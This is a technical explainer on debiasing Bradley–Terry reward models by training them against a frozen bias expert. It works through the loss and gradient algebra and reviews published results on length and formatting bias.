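# Training Bradley–Terry reward models against a fixed bias expert

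## Background: reward models, preference pairs and surface cues

A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses people would like better. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. Because the model learns its scores from human choices, it also picks up patterns in those choices that have little to do with quality. The best documented is a preference for long answers. One proposed remedy is to train the reward model against a fixed bias expert, a second scorer that accounts for the unwanted pattern and stays unchanged during training.

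Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models outside RLHF, to pick the best of several candidate answers or to filter training data. In all these uses the score substitutes for a person's judgement, so any systematic error in it carries over to whatever the developer selects or trains with it.

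### Preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the classic set-up, an annotator converses with a model, sees two possible replies and picks the better one. Many interfaces ask how strongly the annotator prefers one reply, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. This kind of data works in large part because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

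Human annotators are only one source of preference labels. In some datasets, the chosen response is the answer with more upvotes on a public forum. In others, a language model judges the responses, or the pair is built so that the order is known in advance, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. "Chosen" means only that a response ranked above the other one in its pair, so both may be wrong or both may be fine.

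A preference label does not record why the annotator chose one answer over the other. An annotator who picks the longer of two answers may have found it more informative, or may have skimmed both and taken length as a sign of effort, but the label is the same in either case.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn such choices into scores, most developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, and which later served to rank sports teams. Each competitor i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and the probability that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, gives the form that reward modelling uses. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

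P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any real number to a probability, and it maps zero to one half. Its inverse is the log-odds, or logit, log(p / (1 − p)). The difference between two responses' reward scores is therefore the model's log-odds that the first response is preferred to the second.

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that people would pick A about three times out of four. The difference is also the natural logarithm of the odds, since a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. Adding five points to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

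Training makes the predicted probabilities of the observed choices as high as possible. Write Δr for the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss on one pair is

−log σ(Δr).

If annotators chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If they chose B, the margin is −1.1 and the loss is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. An optimiser gradually adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs.

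*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators under which the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. Every response has a definite underlying value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal deviation and chooses whichever response seems better to them. The difference between the deviations on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, independently from one comparison to the next. Because that distribution is symmetric around zero, these assumptions allow for idiosyncratic tastes that cancel out across people, but not for a taste that most annotators share. If nearly everyone slightly prefers longer answers, that preference does not average away, and the fitted score r absorbs it along with everything else that people value.

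The same paper points out that reward-modelling data are sparse. In a public contest between chatbots, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average, so one can estimate each model's strength more or less directly. In a reward-modelling dataset, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so it can't be scored from its own record of wins and losses. The network has to find features of the text that predict winning across many different pairs, then score new responses by those features. Every response has a length, which the network can easily measure.

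### Length and other surface cues

A surface cue is a property of a response that a scorer can detect without understanding the content. Length is the standard example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several more that reward models can favour and simple ways to measure them: the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks, and the double asterisks that mark bold text. Cues such as flattery or agreement with the user's stated opinions are hard to count, and Lambert considers them harder to detect and mitigate than verbosity and formatting habits.

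*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made length a central worry. Its measurements are now mostly of historical interest because it used models of the Llama-7B generation, but it remains the clearest account of the mechanism behind length bias. The study trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on three datasets and measured how often the longer response was the chosen one, how accurately the trained model predicted the choices, and how closely its scores followed length among eight responses to the same prompt.

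| Dataset | Source of the label | Longer response is the chosen one | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (question answering) | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Forum upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The imbalance in the data is mild. On WebGPT, always guessing the longer answer is right only 55.7% of the time, a log-odds of about 0.23. Yet the reward learned from those pairs had a correlation of 0.72 with length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes this as training amplifying the imbalance. That is a fair summary, but the two figures are in different units and can't be compared directly. A correlation measures how consistently the score moves with length, not how far it moves. A scorer that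 used only length could give the longer answer the accurate log-odds of 0.23 and still have a correlation close to 1. So the high correlations don't prove that the models exaggerated the value of length, but they do suggest that the models had learned little else. The accuracies fit that reading, since on WebGPT the trained network beat the always-longer rule by about six percentage points.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data. Most pairs kept margins near zero, so the model never made a firm prediction about them. Its confident predictions were concentrated in pairs that could be decided by length. When it was confidently wrong, in the great majority of cases it had scored the longer response higher and people had chosen the shorter one. A small set of easy examples that fit the usual length pattern seems to have shaped much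 of the score.

Reinforcement learning against these reward models then made answers longer, because length was a reliable way to raise the score. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded closeness to a target length, and trained the language model on that. Simulated annotators preferred the result to the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the learned reward; on RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated annotators were also language models and may have favoured length too, but that cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples on WebGPT produced even longer answers and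 won only 48% of the time.

Length is still some evidence of quality, because a longer answer often contains more, as Singhal and colleagues note. But a score that tracks length this closely cannot distinguish an answer that is longer because it explains more from one that is longer because it repeats itself.

Recent reward models are more accurate but still respond strongly to presentation. The usual test is RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired correct and incorrect responses, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The correct response has a richer style than the incorrect one in Easy pairs, the same style in Normal pairs, and a simpler style in Hard pairs. The three sets use the same answers, so a model that scored only content would do about equally well on each.

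Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a widely used preference dataset. It was right on 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs, the last of which is worse than chance. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in six open reward models before any correction, with accuracies of 83.9–91.9% on Easy pairs and 33.9–53.7% on Hard pairs. Moving the richer style from the correct answer to the incorrect one lowers each model's accuracy by between 30 and 58 percentage points.

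RM-Bench mixes length with formatting, so it cannot isolate the effect of length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measures length bias more narrowly, using a test in which reward models choose the more pleasant of two short scenarios. All the models it analyses favour the longer scenario, by 0.07 to 0.14 log-odds per extra token. Ten extra tokens would therefore raise the probability of preferring a scenario from 50% to between 67% and 80%. The scenarios are about fifteen words long, and I would not expect the same slope for answers of several hundred words.

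Length can raise or lower a reward model's score, depending on the model and its training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer first with a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and then with a padded version of the same correct answer (477 words). Length had a significant effect on all five models. An older model, built on the DeBERTa network, was at chance when the correct answer was concise and picked it far more often when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and appear to have overcorrected.

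### Accounting for the cue during training

More data of the same kind will not necessarily help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same set of comparisons, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. If longer answers win 56% of the time, we cannot tell from the pairs alone whether people valued the length or something that tends to come with it. Information about which cue is unwanted has to come from outside the comparisons.

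Training against a fixed bias expert adds a second scorer for the surface cue. The developer first builds a bias expert b(x, y) that captures only the cue, for example a function of the word count, and freezes it. The main reward r(x, y) then trains on preference pairs as usual, except that the loss adds the expert's margin Δb to the main reward's margin Δr before applying the sigmoid. When length already predicts the choice in a pair, the expert supplies part of the prediction, so the main reward has less to fit. After training, the developer discards the expert and scores responses with r alone, hoping that r has captured the preferences that length could not account for.

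The arithmetic behind this comes from Geoffrey Hinton's products of experts (2002), which combine several models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. With only two outcomes, this is the same as adding log-odds. If one model gives A odds of 3 to 1 and another gives it 2 to 1, the product gives 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%, and the logarithms of 3 and 2 add up to the logarithm of 6. In 2018, researchers found that in datasets for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), a classifier could often predict the label from only one of the two sentences. The next year, Clark et al. and He et al. applied products of experts to text classification, each training a classifier alongside a model of such a shortcut and keeping only the classifier. In 2023, Shen et al. applied the approach to reward models, with length as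 the cue.

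## What counts as a fixed bias expert

A fixed bias expert is a function b(x, y) that scores each response for an unwanted cue. The difference between its scores for two responses, Δb, must be in log-odds, and b must stay frozen while the main reward r trains. The developer may well have trained the expert beforehand.

Δb needs to be in log-odds because training adds it to Δr, which is in log-odds. A raw token count would not work. If two responses differed by 100 tokens, Δb would be 100, and the sigmoid would turn that into near-certainty that people chose the longer one. If they chose the shorter one, the main reward would have to favor it by about 100 just to bring the prediction back to even. Multiplying the count by 0.002 gives the same pair a Δb of 0.2, or a 55% chance that people chose the longer response. That is a plausible description of annotators, but it may still be wrong, since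 using log-odds units does not make an expert calibrated.

### Rules, fitted models and weak networks

The simplest expert is a hand-set rule, usually a constant times length: b = α · len(y). *ODIN* (2024), a study of length bias in reward models, tests this formula with the opposite sign, subtracting α times the token count from the reward during reinforcement learning and tuning α by trial. The rule is transparent and responds only to length, but the developer has to guess or search for α because it isn't learned from the preference data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varies a similar constant, though for a training penalty and not an expert. High settings almost eliminated the measured bias, but the reward model also lost much of its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

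Instead of guessing, the developer can fit a small model to the preferences. The developer measures the cue in both responses of every pair and fits a logistic regression that predicts the choice from the difference alone. The coefficient is in log-odds per token. Evaluators already use a similar regression in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline's. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the length-controlled version, which predicts the judge's choices from the instruction, the chatbot and the length difference, then computes the win rate with the length difference set to zero. This correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and a public contest with human voters from 0.93 to 0.98.

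The remaining option is a network with too little input or too little capacity to do the task properly. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) restricts the input. The task is to label whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. One of the paper's experts was a BERT network (a pre-trained language model) that saw only the hypothesis. It was right on 61.8% of the test pairs in SNLI, a standard dataset, compared with 34.2% for always guessing the most common label. The correct label depends on both sentences, so most of that advantage has to come from patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses.

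In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) restricted the expert's capacity instead. Their expert received both sentences but had 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model, and they did not specify which cue it should use. They then examined the 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with the most confidence. In 86% of them, it had followed one of two known shortcuts, predicting contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation or entailment when the two sentences shared many words.

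A weak network for preference pairs would depend on the same assumption, that a small model learns length and formatting before substance. The developer has to check what the network learned because, unlike a hand-set rule or a length-only regression, it can respond to features other than the intended cues.

### Scores for responses and scores for pairs

So far b has been a property of a single response. A developer could also define the expert as a function that takes both responses and returns one number. The two designs are not interchangeable, because the main reward scores each response alone.

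*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two limitations of Bradley–Terry rewards that matter here: a response's reward doesn't depend on the alternative, and preferences have to be transitive. The margins also have to add up, so if A beats B by 0.3 and B beats C by 0.2, then A beats C by exactly 0.5.

Suppose a pair-level expert returns g(d), where d is the difference in length between the two responses. Score differences add across pairs, so g can be written as a difference between two response scores only if g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t) for any two length differences s and t. The only continuous functions with that property are straight lines through zero, so response scores cannot express a curved function of the length difference. They can express a curved function of each response's own length, because h(len A) − h(len B) is a difference of two scores whatever the shape of h.

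On WebGPT, the always-longer rule adds 0.23 log-odds to the longer response in every pair. Suppose annotators are indifferent among three equally good responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. To restore even odds, the main reward would have to favour the shorter response by 0.23 in each pair, but favouring it by 0.23 in both neighbouring pairs puts the shortest response 0.46 above the longest. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit penalises each extra 100 tokens by about 0.15, which leaves every combined prediction off by about 0.08. If a response-level expert overstated the value of length instead, the main reward could cancel the error exactly, but it would keep that penalty on length after the developer dropped the expert.

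Pair-level experts can still be useful because they can account for patterns that no Bradley–Terry reward can fit. For example, annotators may notice which answer is longer but not by how much, which produces such a pattern in their choices.

Position bias is a clearer example, because position isn't a property of a response. Some judges favour whichever answer they see first. To counter this in GPT-4's ratings, *ODIN* had each pair rated twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and counted a response as the winner only if it had at least one win and at most one tie. A training expert for position would add a constant to the log-odds of the response shown first. No function b(x, y) can do that, because the same response may come first in one comparison and second in another. The main reward doesn't take the order as input either, so it can't learn the cue directly or correct an expert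 that overstates it. If the order was random, position mostly adds noise to the labels. If one model's answers usually came first, the main reward could learn to favour that model's style because of its advantage in position, and a position expert would help. That expert would need a record of the display order, which the labels "chosen" and "rejected" do not contain.

### Why the expert is frozen

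Developers can also train the expert and the main reward together, but the loss depends only on the sum r + b. Adding any function of the response to b and subtracting it from r leaves every prediction unchanged. If longer responses gain 0.002 log-odds per token in the data, the fit is equally good whether b has the whole slope, r has it, or b has 0.005 and r has −0.003. Removing the expert would leave a very different reward in each case.

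More preference data cannot determine how to divide credit between the bias expert and the main reward model, because the objective models only the label, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Something other than the preference loss has to determine the split. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a smaller network, a higher learning rate and noisy input to steer the expert towards length. These choices make the intended split more likely but do not define it.

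*ODIN* uses explicit penalties to separate length from quality. It puts two linear outputs on one network, one for quality and one for length, and adds them in the preference loss. It keeps only the quality output for reinforcement learning. The preference loss depends only on the sum, so it does not determine how the reward is split between the two outputs. *ODIN* therefore adds terms that push the length output to correlate with the token count, push the quality output not to, and keep the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. The paper motivates this with an earlier result that unsupervised training of generative models cannot separate underlying factors without built-in assumptions about the model and the data.

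Training the two models at the same time does not always create the ambiguity. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) update both models together, but the combined loss changes only the main model, while the expert has its own loss, computed from the biased features alone. The expert therefore learns as it would alone, and once it has converged, the result should be close to that of a frozen expert. Shen and colleagues cite this work as their precedent for joint training but describe a single loss for both networks, which brings the ambiguity back. Some methods also mix the types. *CoLD* (2025), which corrects reward models that grade individual steps of a mathematical solution, combines a jointly trained bias estimator with a hand-set length penalty.

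Freezing b removes the freedom, because the main reward then has only one quantity left to fit. But because the expert is fitted first, it captures everything its cue predicts, including effects that have other causes. Suppose annotators care only about completeness, and complete answers tend to be longer. Length will predict the choice in a regression on length alone, so the frozen expert will treat a preference for completeness as a preference for length. The AlpacaEval regression fits the length coefficient alongside the other terms, so those terms can account for some of the effect. An expert fitted alone has no such terms, and once frozen, it can't be adjusted while the main reward is trained.

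This is likely to be common, because the cues are useful. Wang and colleagues stress that the surface cues their reward model exploited do predict the chosen response in the training data. Their remedy, which uses no expert, is to estimate how each training pair affects performance on different kinds of test pairs, give each pair a single weight, and retrain.

### The shape of the length effect

A length expert also needs a function that relates length to score. Multiplying length by a constant assumes that going from 20 to 40 tokens affects the score as much as going from 220 to 240. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026; the method is called FiMi-RM) examines this assumption most closely.

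The researchers first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. They then train a tiny network of about 6,400 parameters, whose only input is the number of tokens in a response, to track the reward model's scores as closely as possible. Finally, they continue training the reward model on preferences while penalizing any correlation between its scores and the tiny network's output. During this stage, training alternates between the two networks, with eight steps for each.

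For responses under about 100 tokens, the fitted curve rises almost in a straight line. Beyond that it flattens, and in some cases it declines slightly. A straight-line expert with a slope taken from short responses would therefore overstate the value of length for long ones. An expert could follow this curve and still score each response separately, because the curve depends only on that response's length. But the curve describes what a reward model learned from one family of dialogue data, with most responses under 300 tokens. It might have a different shape for annotators' own preferences or for data with longer answers.

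FiMi-RM's tiny network would not qualify as a fixed bias expert as it stands, because it keeps training in the last stage and its score never enters the preference prediction. Its training objective is also the absolute value of a correlation, which stays the same if the network's output is multiplied by ten or its sign is reversed. A developer who wanted to add this output to Δr would first have to fit it to actual choices so that it had the right sign and was in log-odds.

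Zhao and colleagues tested the resulting reward models separately on pairs in which people chose the longer response (58% of the test set) and pairs in which they rejected it. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: all pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Gemma2-9B: all pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
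| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| *ODIN* | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The gap between the two groups shrinks from 24 to 8 points on Qwen and from 33 to 3 on Gemma, while overall accuracy barely changes. The researchers argue that the lower accuracy on chosen-longer pairs does not reflect a loss of ability, since a model that ranked purely by length would score 100% there. This is a fair point about the ordinary model, but it does not show that equal accuracy on both groups is the right target. If longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, a scorer that judged content well could still be more accurate on pairs where length and content favor the same answer. The researchers leave open whether human preferences are independent of length, and note that users sometimes ask for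 detailed answers.

The bend in the curve looks real, but there is little evidence that correcting for it matters. When the researchers replaced the tiny network with a straight line, the length-controlled win rate of the best of eight responses fell only from 72.6% to 71.7%, compared with 68–69% for the ordinary reward model. Two other curved networks did slightly worse than the straight line, and a polynomial did worse than no correction.

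In the same study, the win rate dropped to 71.2% when the tiny network was frozen in the last stage. That network has to follow the reward model's bias, which changes as the penalty acts on it. A product-of-experts expert instead describes how a cue relates to people's choices in the dataset, and those choices stay the same throughout training, so the result doesn't seem to count against freezing this kind of expert.

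### Experts that are too broad or too narrow

The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is that an expert should capture only the unwanted cue. He et al. locate the bias in the relation between a feature and the label, which may hold in the training data but not elsewhere. The feature itself may be harmless or even necessary. An expert built on a chosen set of features can therefore wrongly include useful information or miss part of the bias.

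Their bag-of-words expert shows how a bias expert can pick up useful information. It receives the words of both sentences without their order, so it cannot represent their exact meaning. It was still right on 81.2% of the SNLI test pairs, far more often than the expert given only the hypothesis. As they point out, a bag of words narrows down the possible meanings, so such accuracy can't all come from bias. The problem would be worse for preference pairs. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the words "Canberra" and "Sydney" are enough to separate a right answer from a wrong one. An expert that receives those words will explain part of the preference for correct answers, which leaves the main reward with less training signal to learn it.

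Hiding part of the input does not fully solve this. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues caution that a hypothesis-only model can use information the task requires. A network that scored responses without seeing the prompt would have the same defect, since its scores could not reflect relevance to the prompt but could still reflect whether an explanation is clear or a statement is false.

Sanh and colleagues measured how the expert's size affects the main model. With the 4-million-parameter expert, the main model's accuracy on MNLI, another inference dataset, was 81.4%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. Its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on sentence pairs that share most of their words but where the first does not entail the second. With a 41.4-million-parameter expert, the main model reached 97% on those difficult pairs, but only 3% on similar pairs where entailment did hold. Its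 accuracy on MNLI was 28%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The larger expert had accounted for so much of the ordinary data that the main model learned to answer "not entailed" for almost every pair with overlapping words.

But an expert's size alone does not determine its breadth. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried experts of several sizes on individual cues. In a fact-checking task, the best expert for shortcuts in the claim was as large as the main model, while the best one for shortcuts in the evidence was the smallest BERT they tried. For a word-overlap cue in MNLI, that smallest BERT beat the usual logistic regression on examples that break the pattern (45.3% against 38.9%), but did about 3.5 points worse on ordinary examples. They trained each expert only on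 examples that displayed its cue, which may have kept even the large ones from learning much else.

An expert that is too narrow fails less visibly. A length scorer accounts only for length, so every other surface preference stays in the residual along with the content. If annotators also like bold headings and cheerful openings, the main reward model will still learn to score them higher.

A developer could easily add some of these cues by putting the simple counts from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* into one regression with length. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead train a separate expert for each cue and add the experts' log-probabilities to the main model's, so that no expert learns relations between the cues.

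Fitting experts separately can count the same evidence twice. Long answers tend to have more bold type, so a length expert and a formatting expert will both include the effect that the two cues jointly predict. Adding the experts together then overstates that effect, whereas a single regression on both counts would divide it between them. An extra expert can also do harm when its cue is irrelevant. In the study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, adding an expert for negation words sometimes lowered accuracy on a test set that contained no examples of that cue.

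Flattery is harder to add because an expert has to understand the user's opinion, the response and often the facts to tell flattery from agreement with a correct statement. An expert that understands this much could also learn to recognise good answers.

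## The combined loss and how it changes the gradient

A frozen expert affects training only through its margin Δb on each pair. This margin changes the size of the pair's gradient with respect to the main reward, but not its direction.

### From two probabilities to one loss

Take a single preference pair. The main reward gives the chosen response a probability of σ(Δr), and the expert gives it σ(Δb). A product of experts multiplies the two probabilities for each possible outcome:

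- chosen response preferred: σ(Δr) · σ(Δb)
- rejected response preferred: (1 − σ(Δr)) · (1 − σ(Δb))

These products do not sum to one, so each has to be divided by their total. The total cancels if we work with odds. Since σ(z) / (1 − σ(z)) = e^z, the combined odds in favour of the chosen response are

e^Δr · e^Δb = e^(Δr + Δb),

and the probability with those odds is σ(Δr + Δb). Multiplying and renormalising therefore adds the logits. Suppose the main reward gives the chosen response 0.6 and the expert gives it 0.7. The products are 0.42 and 0.12, and 0.42 / 0.54 is about 0.78. The logits are 0.41 and 0.85, and the sigmoid of their sum is also about 0.78.

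The training loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of this combined probability:

ℓ = −log σ(Δr + Δb).

Work on text classification uses the same loss in several notations. He and colleagues add the two classifiers' logits, while Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, add log-probabilities. The results agree because log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant shared across outcomes, which renormalising removes. Sanh and colleagues analyse the two-outcome case, the closest match to preference pairs. They write the loss as −m − w + log(1 + e^(m + w)), where m is the main model's logit and w is the frozen model's. With m = Δr and w = Δb, this equals −log σ(Δr + Δb).

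Shen and colleagues write the combined reward as proportional to the product of the two models' outputs. This is correct if the outputs are probabilities, but multiplying raw scores would not work, since −2 and −3 would give +6.

### The gradient

Write z = Δr + Δb. The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)). The main reward's parameters affect z only through Δr, because the expert is frozen, so the chain rule gives

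∇ℓ = −(1 − σ(Δr + Δb)) ∇Δr.

Here ∇Δr is the gradient of the chosen response's score minus the gradient of the rejected response's score. Gradient descent moves against ∇ℓ, so it raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the weight 1 − σ(Δr + Δb). Plain Bradley–Terry training has the same formula with Δb = 0.

The weight always lies between 0 and 1, so however confident the expert is, it can change how much a pair counts but cannot make that pair favour the rejected response. The expert can still change the direction of a whole training step, because a step adds up many pairs and the expert alters their proportions.

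The weight is a single number, so it scales the pair's whole gradient. If the chosen answer is both longer and more accurate, a length expert weakens the training signal for accuracy as well as for length. The main reward model then has to learn about accuracy from the signal that remains and from other pairs.

Plain training weights each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(Δr), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a form of implicit hard-example mining. That is a good description, although the survey places the largest gradients at pairs whose responses have similar scores, where the weight is only 0.5. The weight approaches 1 when the model confidently scores the rejected response higher. With an expert added, a pair counts as hard if the main reward and the expert together predict it badly.

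### How large the weights are

The table below shows the weight on a pair at different levels of expert confidence. In the Δr = 0 column, the main reward has no preference yet, and plain training would give every pair a weight of 0.5. In the Δr = 1 column, the main reward already favours the chosen response with a probability of 0.73, and plain training would give a weight of 0.27.

| Expert's probability for the chosen response | Δb | Weight at Δr = 0 | Weight at Δr = 1 |
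|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | −0.847 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | −2.197 | 0.9 | 0.77 |

At Δr = 0, the weight is one minus the expert's probability for the chosen response. A bias-conflicting pair with an expert probability of 0.1 therefore starts with nine times the weight of a bias-aligned pair with a probability of 0.9. When the main reward favours the chosen response by one unit in both pairs, the ratio rises to almost 20.

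As a function of Δr, the weight follows the same S-shaped curve as in plain training, but shifted sideways so that it reaches 0.5 at Δr = −Δb instead of Δr = 0. Sanh and colleagues use this shift to distinguish the cases in which the frozen model is confidently right, uncertain or confidently wrong. They note that if the frozen model is confidently wrong, the main model still receives a gradient when its own logit favours the correct label by about 5. At a margin of 5, the weight is only 0.007 in plain training but 0.5 when the expert's margin is −5.

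A length expert fitted to real preferences will often be much less confident than this. On WebGPT, where annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, an expert that knew only which answer was longer would give starting weights of 0.44 and 0.56. An average length effect of this size changes the weights only slightly, though an expert can reach 0.9 on data with a stronger cue or on pairs that differ greatly in length.

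### Balance between aligned and conflicting pairs

These modest changes are enough to remove the initial pull towards the cue, provided that the expert is calibrated. Consider all the pairs in which the expert gives its favoured response a probability p. If it is calibrated, a share p of those pairs are bias-aligned and a share 1 − p are bias-conflicting. At Δr = 0 an aligned pair has a weight of 1 − p and a conflicting pair has a weight of p. The totals are

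- aligned pairs: p(1 − p)
- conflicting pairs: (1 − p)p

and they are equal for every p. With p = 0.9, plain training would give the 90 aligned pairs in every hundred a total weight of 45, against 5 for the ten conflicting pairs. With the expert, both groups have a total weight of 9. The few conflicting pairs pull away from the cue exactly as hard as the many aligned pairs pull towards it, so training starts with no net push to reward the cue.

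The two totals balance only if the expert's probability p is right. If annotators chose the favoured response in a share q of these pairs, the aligned total minus the conflicting total is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p. If the expert overstates the cue (p > q), the gradient pushes against it from the first step, and if the expert understates it (p < q), part of the original push towards it remains.

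An expert can also be calibrated overall but wrong for a recognisable group of pairs. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time for open-ended requests and 50% for factual questions, and both kinds are equally common. A length expert that does not take the prompt as input will predict 60% for both. The main reward does take the prompt as input, so training pushes it to favour longer answers to open-ended requests and shorter answers to factual questions.

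Clark and colleagues produced a clear case of this in a synthetic experiment on natural language inference. They added a token to the start of the second sentence. In most examples the token matched the correct label 90% of the time, and in the rest it was random. A marker at the end of the sentence showed which kind of example it was. The expert received only the first token, so it could not tell the two kinds apart. The main model received the whole input and learned to subtract the expert's prediction where the marker showed that the token was random. When tested without the expert on those examples, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the token indicated. With three labels, a model that ignored the token would have assigned about 33%.

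Clark and colleagues' remedy was to multiply the expert's log-probabilities by a factor that the main model learns for each example, which brought the average on this dataset to 34.5%. But learning the factor restores some of the freedom that freezing the expert was meant to remove. The factor can fall to zero, which lets the main model absorb the bias, and they found that this sometimes happened.

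The balance also reduces the total gradient. With a calibrated expert, a pair's average starting weight is 2p(1 − p), compared with 0.5 in plain training. At p = 0.9 that is 0.18, a little over a third of the plain weight. He and colleagues describe this as a smaller effective training set, and it may help explain why their models converged slowly. They trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four, and their other models for 80 instead of 30.

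### The same loss as a penalty on agreement

He and colleagues also show that the combined loss equals the ordinary loss plus a regulariser, an extra term that discourages some kinds of solution. For a preference pair, the algebra starts by writing the combined probability out in full:

σ(Δr + Δb) = σ(Δr)σ(Δb) / A,

where A = σ(Δr)σ(Δb) + (1 − σ(Δr))(1 − σ(Δb)).

Taking the negative logarithm gives

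ℓ = −log σ(Δr) + log A − log σ(Δb).

The first term is the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The last term contains only the frozen expert, so it has no effect on the main reward. So the method adds only log A to ordinary training.

A is the probability that a winner drawn at random from the main reward's probabilities is the same response as one drawn separately from the expert's. Minimising the loss therefore means fitting the labels while keeping A as low as possible. The penalty on A does not depend on which response people chose.

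The derivative of log A with respect to Δr is σ(Δr + Δb) − σ(Δr), the amount by which the expert moves the combined prediction away from the main reward's prediction. If Δr = 0 and the expert gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9, the derivative is 0.4. The ordinary loss pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.5 and the log A penalty pushes it down by 0.4, leaving the weight of 0.1 shown in the table above. If the expert instead gives the rejected response a probability of 0.9, the penalty adds 0.4 to the ordinary push, for a total weight of 0.9.

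If the expert is uninformative (Δb = 0), A is one half whatever the main reward predicts, so the penalty is constant and training is the same as plain Bradley–Terry. If the expert is certain and correct, A approaches σ(Δr), so the penalty cancels the ordinary loss and the pair contributes no gradient to the main reward. If the expert is certain and wrong, the pair's weight stays close to 1 until the main reward's margin is large enough to offset the expert's.

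A hand-set length rule can accidentally make near-certain predictions. At 0.002 log-odds per token, a difference of 2,000 tokens gives Δb = 4, or a 98% probability that the longer response is preferred. The pair then almost drops out of training if people chose the longer response, but starts with a weight of 0.98 if they chose the shorter one.

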